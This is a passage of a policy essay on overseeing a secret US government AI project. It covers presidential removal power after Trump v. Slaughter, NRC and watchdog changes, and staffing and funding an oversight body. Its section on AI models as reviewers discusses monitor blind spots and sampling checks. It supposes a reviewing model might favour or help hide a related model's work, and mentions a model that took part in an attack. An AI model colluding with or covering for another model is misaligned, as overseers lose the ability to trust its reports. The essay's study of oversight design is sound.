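The Supreme Court nearly eliminated the exception on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The justices upheld the dismissal 6–3. Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. He considered all of this executive power and reasoned that, because executive power belongs to the president, the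 president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it.

The ruling affects agencies well beyond the FTC. On October 19 the Court declined to hear a similar case from a former labor board member, which left her removal in place and the board's members without protection from being removed, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted that dozens of commissions, including the NRC, would lose their independence.

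Experts disagree about whether the Supreme Court's ruling ends energy regulators' protection from removal. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes the law professor Joel Eisen, who thinks no legal doctrine now stops a president from removing energy regulators he disagrees with. Ari Peskoe of Harvard pointed out that the ruling does not explicitly end their protection, so the question may not be settled until a president dismisses a regulator and that person sues.

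Roberts left some exceptions open, including one for the Federal Reserve, because Congress also kept the early national banks at a distance from the president. An AI safety board could not point to a similar history. In a companion case, the Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had claimed to have cause to dismiss her, but his administration had not let her argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

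### What remains for an AI safety board

A board with stop authority would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members at any time, whatever the law said about their terms. A board that only investigated and reported to Congress would have a better claim to protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and repeated an earlier statement that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may count as such help.

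A case involving the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) suggests that this opening is narrow. The NTSB investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent them. Trump fired its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and Judge Dabney Friedrich threw out Brown's lawsuit on October 31, 2026. She agreed that Trump had violated the law on dismissing NTSB members but found that the law could not bind him after *Slaughter*. *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, reports that she counted investigating accidents among the board's executive functions, along with assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations. Hoff's *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (2026) also reports that she relied on the June decision.

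Judge Friedrich's ruling is only a trial court decision, and another judge might treat a board with no binding powers differently. But a body that investigated AI accidents would look a lot like the NTSB. The more power Congress gives a safety board, the less it can protect the members' jobs. Congress could work around this by creating two bodies, a licensing board whose members the president can dismiss and an investigator that works for Congress and has no authority over the project. If the president dismissed the licensing board's members, Congress would still have an investigator who knew what they had been about to refuse.

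Other common safeguards are weaker now. Sotomayor pointed out that a president can defeat a party-balance requirement by dismissing every member from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. With enough dismissals, the president could reduce a commission to its chair.

When the Court has struck down a limit on dismissals, it has usually left the rest of the law in force. A rule that the project must get an AI oversight board's approval before training a model should therefore survive, even if the board's members lost their protection from dismissal.

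### Dismissals among the watchdogs of secret work

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how counterterrorism programs, many of them secret, affect people's privacy. Its members can see classified information but can't order an agency to stop anything. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one person on a five-member board that needs three for a quorum. The remaining member and the staff could finish some existing work but couldn't issue a report on the full board's authority. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were unlawful, and an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board's statute doesn't expressly limit dismissals, so its members had little protection even before *Slaughter*.

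Four days after taking office in 2025, Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments, either of which might run an AI project. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. If the president obeys it, a notice rule may give an inspector time to finish a report and warn Congress.

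### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The NRC has kept its licensing power, but the White House now has much more influence over how the agency uses it. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent regulators to submit their important rules to a White House office for review. Earlier presidents had mostly limited such review to departments they directly controlled. The order also told the White House budget office to adjust how it released money to these agencies so that their spending would fit the president's priorities.

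In May Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. He told it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, reconsider its radiation limits and reduce its staff. He also told it to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Congress had separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974, so the order partly brought back the conflict between the two.

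In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC, without giving a cause. The Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026) lists the NRC among several agencies where Trump dismissed members to make way for his own appointees.

Some reactors can now start without an NRC license. In May 2025, Trump issued orders expanding the use of reactors that the Energy Department or the military authorizes. The Energy Department's pilot program aimed to have at least three test reactors running by July 4, 2026. The NRC still licenses commercial plants, but in autumn 2026 it adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse data from Energy Department and Pentagon reactor projects. Opponents warned that some of the data might be classified, which could weaken civilian oversight. The NRC replied that the rule did not allow it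 to "forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

The NRC has also proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that defends the changes at the agency, reports that Seth Cohen sat on the committee steering the rewrite. Cohen, a lawyer, had arrived with Trump's cost-cutting team and later became chief nuclear policy counsel at the Energy Department, according to the same commentary.

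Between July 2024 and June 2026, the NRC's staff fell from 2,957 to 2,477, according to a GAO report described by Freedom Bunker. The agency let only four people go, and about nine in ten departures were resignations or retirements. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions in fiscal 2027. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

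### The arguments over presidential control

The administration's practical argument is that the NRC was too slow. The agency had about 4,000 employees in 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors in Georgia. In September 2026, with a much smaller staff, it approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Slow licensing also makes people less safe if it keeps coal plants running. Many Democrats shared the complaint, and in 2024 large bipartisan majorities in Congress passed a law to make the NRC more efficient. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says soaring demand for power requires regulators to act faster.

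The other argument is democratic. Rogers (2026) writes in *The executive branch needs an executive* that voters can fire a president but not a commissioner. Roberts similarly argued that the public should know whom to blame when officials use power badly. An AI safety board could make a disastrous mistake by halting a project the country needed, and voters would have no way to remove its members.

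Critics reply that some decisions should depend on evidence that doesn't change with elections. Jody Freeman of Harvard recalled that federal energy regulators resisted Trump's efforts to favor coal in his first term, but told Clark and colleagues that she strongly doubted they would do so again. *A President Unbound*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, points out that the Supreme Court had explicitly rejected the theory behind *Slaughter* in an earlier case.

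A faster approval doesn't show whether the reactor is safe, since a mistake in the review might not appear for decades. Most of the NRC officials and outside stakeholders GAO interviewed were not concerned about the agency's ability to ensure safety. GAO considered it too soon to judge whether the new efficiency measures had made up for the lost staff.

The democratic argument for presidential removal power is weaker for a secret AI project than for the NRC. Voters can blame a president for dismissing a safety board only if they know about the dismissal and the board's findings, and they might learn of neither if the project is classified.

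### Protections that don't depend on job security

Congress could put the overseer in the legislative branch, like GAO. GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so this overseer could inspect and report but probably not license or halt anything. It would also depend on Congress for money. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though the final law did not make that cut. The boundary of the legislative branch is also in dispute. Trump tried to dismiss the register of copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress, and she has kept her post while her case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

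A better quorum rule would treat approvals and inspections differently. The law could require four votes from a five-seat board to approve a dangerous step, even when some seats are empty, while letting a single member order a short halt and letting staff inspect when the board has no members. Dismissing critics would then not help the president win approval. The law should give inspection powers directly to the staff, because judges have disagreed about whether staff can keep using powers delegated by a board that has lost its quorum. This would not protect the staff from dismissal. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that presidents can reclassify civil servants as policymakers, which makes them easier to dismiss.

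Holdover provisions let members stay after their terms end until the Senate confirms successors. This prevents vacancies caused by delay, but the president can still dismiss a holdover member. A member who hopes for another term also has a reason to avoid upsetting the president.

Multi-year funding would protect the overseer from a yearly fight over its budget, but officials would still have to release and spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without asking Congress each year. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Fed that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter. An AI law could pay each year's full budget into the overseer's account automatically, but a director who wanted to do nothing could still leave it unspent.

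Congress could also require the president to choose members from a list drawn up by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. He already picks members of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board this way. A list would make it harder to appoint an unqualified ally, though a president could ignore it and leave the seats empty. He might also challenge the requirement in court, citing Roberts' statement that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". The Academies rely on federal contracts for much of their income, so he could pressure them too.

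The most useful protection would be a rule that the project can't start a training run while the board lacks enough members to approve it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission lost its quorum for six months in 2017 and could not approve major gas pipelines, so the industry pressed the White House and the Senate to fill the seats. An empty seat on the nuclear weapons safety board puts no similar pressure on the Energy Department, because the department's work continues.

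This duty would encourage a president to fill the seats, but he might fill them with allies. Senate confirmation would be the main check on that. He might also order the project to go ahead without approval. Outsiders would have trouble challenging him in court, since they might not know about the run, and few could show the personal harm that judges usually require before hearing a case.

The president could not dismiss a second overseer based abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American companies' models, and the two countries have shared nuclear weapon secrets under an agreement since 1958. British inspectors at an American project could report to their own government if the American board stopped working. But the president could withdraw their access at once, and the British government might keep quiet to preserve its other ties with the United States. The inspectors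 could not halt the project unless a treaty gave them that authority or Britain supplied something the project needed, such as computing power.

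## Staffing a cleared technical workforce

An oversight board can't judge a training run unless its staff understand the training logs, even if all its seats are filled and its funding is secure. The overseer would need at least six kinds of specialist, all with security clearances.

| Skill | What the specialist would do | Why cleared people are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Design tests and check whether models recognize them | The field is young, and many evaluators are foreign nationals or depend on AI companies for access |
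| Training engineering | Read training code and work out what it rewards | A few companies employ nearly all of them, at very high pay |
| Interpretability | Study a model's internal workings for signs of deception | Very few people do this, and many are recent graduates from abroad |
| Security | Test isolation, permissions and alarms | Many have clearances, but intelligence agencies and the project would compete for them |
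| Safety-case review | Find gaps in the project's arguments | Nuclear and aviation engineers can do it, but must first learn how AI fails |
| Investigation | Interview staff and reconstruct incidents | Inspectors general employ investigators, but few of them can interpret agents' logs |

Nationality rules out many candidates. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, and many researchers at American AI laboratories came from other countries. A naturalized citizen can apply, but close relatives abroad may count against her.

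Pay is the next obstacle. Most federal salaries are capped at about $197,000 a year in 2026, although some agencies can pay more. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. An engineer who left a lab to join the overseer would usually lose unvested shares and would have to sell any vested shares whose value depended on the project.

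In 2025, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The NRC's hiring process averaged 148 days, according to an inspector general's report described by FEDweek. If the clearance process began only after the hiring process ended, a new specialist would start classified work about 13 months after applying, while AI companies can make an offer in weeks.

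### How many people the overseer would need

A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. After leave, sickness and training, an employee works about 35 of those hours, so each post needs about five people. Three sites with two posts each would need about 30 people before the overseer hired any specialists.

Suppose the AI overseer then hired 20 evaluators, 10 training engineers, 8 interpretability researchers, 12 security experts, 12 safety-case reviewers and 8 investigators. This would bring its technical staff to 100. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board plans for about one lawyer, manager or support employee for every two technical staff, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). At the same ratio, the AI overseer would have 150 employees.

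The Board spent $29.3 million on salaries and benefits in fiscal 2025 for the equivalent of 112 full-time staff, or about $262,000 each. At that rate, 150 people would cost about $39 million a year, not counting rent, travel and computing.

The NRC lost 12.4 percent of its staff in fiscal 2025, up from 7.6 percent the year before, according to GAO figures reported by Freedom Bunker. If the AI overseer lost technical staff at the same rate and took 13 months to replace each one, about 13 of its 100 technical posts would be vacant at any time. To keep 100 people at work, it should hire for 113 posts or start replacing people before they leave.

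Agencies can also lose many staff at once. The number of federal employees overseeing the contractors who are cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025, mostly because employees accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reports that the Energy Department had recorded no work stoppage from the vacancies, but that officials worried about burnout and safety. GAO found that more than half of the general and nuclear engineering positions across the department's cleanup program were vacant, measured against the program's 2023 estimate of its needs.

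The NNSA's federal workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 in a little over a year, according to Defense Daily, while its workload was the largest since the Cold War. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the agency had lost more staff than it had recently gained. These employees are the builder's own overseers, so an outside body would have more problems to catch while it might be losing staff itself.

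### How existing bodies compare

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | 110 (September 2025) | $42 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,477 (June 2026) | About $971 million (fiscal 2026) |
| US center for testing AI | "Tiny", according to AP | $10 million (November 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About $80 million (from AP's comparison) |

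The Safety Board is closest in size to the hypothetical AI overseer, but the law caps it at 130 employees. It had no dedicated AI staff in September 2025, according to Scott Lee's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). The White House has requested $45 million and 120 full-time staff for fiscal 2027, but House appropriators would keep the Board at $42 million (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB would again receive $42 million under House Apps bill*).

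The NRC is much larger, but its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $892 million for fiscal 2027, about 8 percent less than in 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US center for testing AI, has the most relevant expertise. Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of the center's parent institute has filled in since.

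In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. AP later reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Moving three people can remove much of a small body's leadership without dismissing anyone or amending a law, though some people think the shift toward the White House could bring the center more attention and money.

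In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A larger budget would help with hiring, but the center would still lack the separate management an overseer needs.

### What went wrong inside the Safety Board

An oversight body can have good engineers and still work badly. In a 2025 review of the Safety Board's management, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tracked 41 recommendations that outside reviewers had made since 2015. Seven came from GAO, 19 from the NRC's inspector general, who also audits the Board, and 15 from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government agencies.

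By June 2025 the Board had fully addressed 36 of them, though the inspector general had not yet formally closed four of those. It had partly addressed the other five.

The Board's problems were worst around 2018, when the Academy and the inspector general traced much of its trouble to a "divisive and dysfunctional" relationship among its members. Staff and members also lost confidence in each other. In 2017 the Board scored about 39 out of 100 on a measure of employee engagement and satisfaction. The score reached 70 in 2024, after training, new procedures and the departure of every member who had served in 2018.

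Congress had helped with those departures by passing a law in December 2019 that stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended. Board officials told GAO that this was meant to move out members who didn't cooperate. The rule ended the quarrel, but it also helped to empty the Board, because presidents and the Senate took so long to replace members. The Board has not had five members since 2017. One new member took office nearly two years into a five-year term, because the term had started while the seat was empty.

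The unfinished recommendations concerned empty seats, workforce planning, slow procedures, internal communication, and the division of work between members and staff. At the end of 2024, almost 60 percent of the Board's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review, partly because employees put safety work first. The Board took 18 months to write its first workforce plan, which didn't specify who would carry out each goal or by when. GAO later reported that the Board expects to finish revising the plan in fiscal 2027.

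An AI overseer's members might quarrel even more, because experts disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is. Congress should decide in advance which decisions need a vote and put one executive director in charge of the staff. The Safety Board now has such a director, but the first one resigned in August 2022 and the Board didn't hire the current one until December 2023. The Board had closed most of the recommendations about its management shortly before it fell to a single member, so good management could not make up for a president who left seats empty.

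### What better recruitment would cost

Congress could let the overseer pay specialists more than other federal employees. An extra $400,000 a year for each of the 70 specialists in the example would cost $28 million, bringing total salaries and benefits to about $67 million, still less than the British institute's estimated budget. But the president earns $400,000 and most members of Congress earn $174,000, so legislators might balk at paying an engineer more than either. Residents working night shifts at ordinary federal pay might also resent the difference.

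Special pay also helps only if managers use it. In July 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. Over the next two years the agency used only the bonus power, paying 18 employees a total of $335,000 for performance, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. NRC officials said they first needed to finish a reorganization and a workforce planning tool, which the agency had delayed several times. An AI law should let the overseer use its hiring powers from the first day, even before its workforce plan is complete.

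Secondments would bring in people who want to help for a year or two without leaving their careers. Universities and nonprofits can already lend staff to federal agencies. But a specialist whose two-year secondment started before the eight-month clearance process would spend a third of it waiting. Secondees also have a stake in the employer they will return to, so they should not lead a review that could affect it.

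A federally funded research center could offer more permanent jobs. The government pays for such a center, but a nonprofit or university runs it and can pay more than the ordinary federal scale. The center could test models and check safety cases, which is similar to the work the Aerospace Corporation does for military launches. The overseer's own employees would make the decisions. The overseer would have to hold the contract, because the project could otherwise end it after an unwelcome report. The overseer would also need enough experts of its own to notice when the center was wrong.

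Reserve clearances would shorten the wait. If the government cleared 40 potential employees in advance and paid each for two weeks of training a year, at about $5,000 a week, the training would cost about $400,000 a year, which is cheap compared with leaving a dozen posts vacant. But Congress or the president would have to make an exception to the rule that agencies must establish a need for access before clearing someone. The security agencies would also have to keep checking people who might never serve.

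A training program like the one at Naval Reactors would take longer. The overseer could hire graduates who had not yet worked for an AI company, teach them to read logs and to test monitors by attacking them, and examine them before they could approve anything. At Hanford, an employee with two to five years' experience can still count as a "new hire", and some project directors take up to 10 years to qualify fully. AI skills are newer, so a talented graduate might catch up much faster. But nobody could train an experienced team in the first few months of a race, so Congress would have to start the training program before the president started the AI project.

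Trainees also need experienced people to learn from, and the NRC has lost many of its own. *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation published by Grist, found that losses were especially heavy among employees with at least 10 years' service and in the teams that handle reactor and materials safety. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that "interns and fellows" would replace those who left, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.

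### AI models as reviewers

The overseer could use AI models for some of this work. A model can read thousands of agent transcripts overnight, compare a safety case with the test results behind it, and list every change to permissions. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the NRC hopes AI tools will cut inspectors' administrative work, help technical reviewers find information, and give newer employees access to the agency's accumulated knowledge.

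The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board adopted stricter rules in January 2026. Under its *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), staff may not put classified information into any AI tool on the Board's network. Qualified experts must check the output, and AI may not be the "sole or primary basis" for anything the Board does.

An AI overseer would have trouble following those rules. Nearly all its evidence would be classified, so it would need to run models on its own isolated computers. If a model reads a million transcripts and sends 200 of them to an inspector, its selection effectively determines which ones a person reads. The inspector may check all 200 carefully and still miss a serious problem in a transcript the model didn't send.

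The reviewing model may also share the faults of the model it reviews. Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 dangerous actions. If they miss them independently, both will miss only about one. But if they learned from similar data, they might both miss the same eight, and adding the second model would reduce the number of missed actions only from 10 to 8. A reviewer might also recognize a related model's work and rate it too favorably, or help to hide it. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack ran this risk by relying on a model that had taken part in it.

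The overseer should therefore use models from different developers, and keep some older ones that it has tested for a long time. This would be harder if the project had absorbed every American developer, so the overseer could obtain copies of several companies' models before the project started. These would fall behind the project's new models, but could still do simple jobs such as checking whether someone had turned off an alarm.

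Inspectors could measure a reviewer's performance by hiding known problems in the transcripts it reviews. They should also read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as safe. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the passed transcripts contained a problem they would recognize. Among a million passed transcripts, nearly 10,000 could still contain such a problem. Random checks can therefore reveal a bad reviewer, but a clean result doesn't show that the reviewer catches very rare misconduct.

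### When every expert comes from the project

If the project hires nearly everyone in the country who can train a frontier model, and the private laboratories close or become its contractors, an evaluator at the overseer would have only one likely future employer. She might describe a serious flaw as a "concern" because she expects to work with the project's engineers next year, even if nobody has offered her a job in return for a favorable report.

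Rotating inspectors every 18 months stops them from growing too close to one group of engineers. But if the rotation ends their employment, all of them will soon be looking for work, which can worsen another kind of capture, where inspectors go easy on a possible future employer. The overseer should move them to another site or to headquarters and offer promotions, so that a person can spend a whole career with the overseer.

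Staff who hope to work for a builder again are a greater risk to an overseer's independence than staff who simply used to work for one. Many of the Safety Board's technical staff came from the Navy's nuclear program, the weapons field or commercial nuclear power. They know where engineers cut corners, and they can find jobs in several industries, so they depend less on any one employer. An AI overseer should also hire former project staff, but perhaps limit them to a third of its specialists and not assign them to any model they helped build.

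Officials can also move between a regulator and the agency promoting the technology, as Seth Cohen did between the NRC and the Energy Department. At a meeting in Idaho in summer 2025, he told department officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records ProPublica reviewed. His remark doesn't prove that the NRC's staff obeyed.

Cooling-off rules would reduce the temptation. The law could bar the overseer's specialists from working for the project or its contractors for two years after they leave. Few people would accept such a ban without compensation, since they might have no other way to use their skills. If 14 of the 70 specialists left each year and each received $250,000 a year during the ban, the overseer would be paying 28 former employees at any time, which would cost $7 million a year. The project's engineers should face a shorter ban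 on joining the overseer, so that nobody approves a safeguard they recently designed.

Divestment is simpler, because federal law already forbids employees to work on matters that affect their investments and can let them postpone the capital gains tax when they sell to avoid a conflict. An AI law could require the overseer's staff to sell any shares in the project's contractors and major suppliers before they start. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly, so the law could let an independent trustee hold them for a few months while the employee works on unrelated matters. Unvested shares are a bigger problem, because the employee would have to give them up and the overseer probably couldn't afford to replace them.

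Even under strict rules, the overseer would depend on the project if nobody else could train experts. The government could pay universities and nonprofit testers to keep studying frontier models outside the project, using their own computers and unclassified models. These groups would lag behind the secret work, but the overseer could recruit from them, and its staff could take jobs there instead of at the project.
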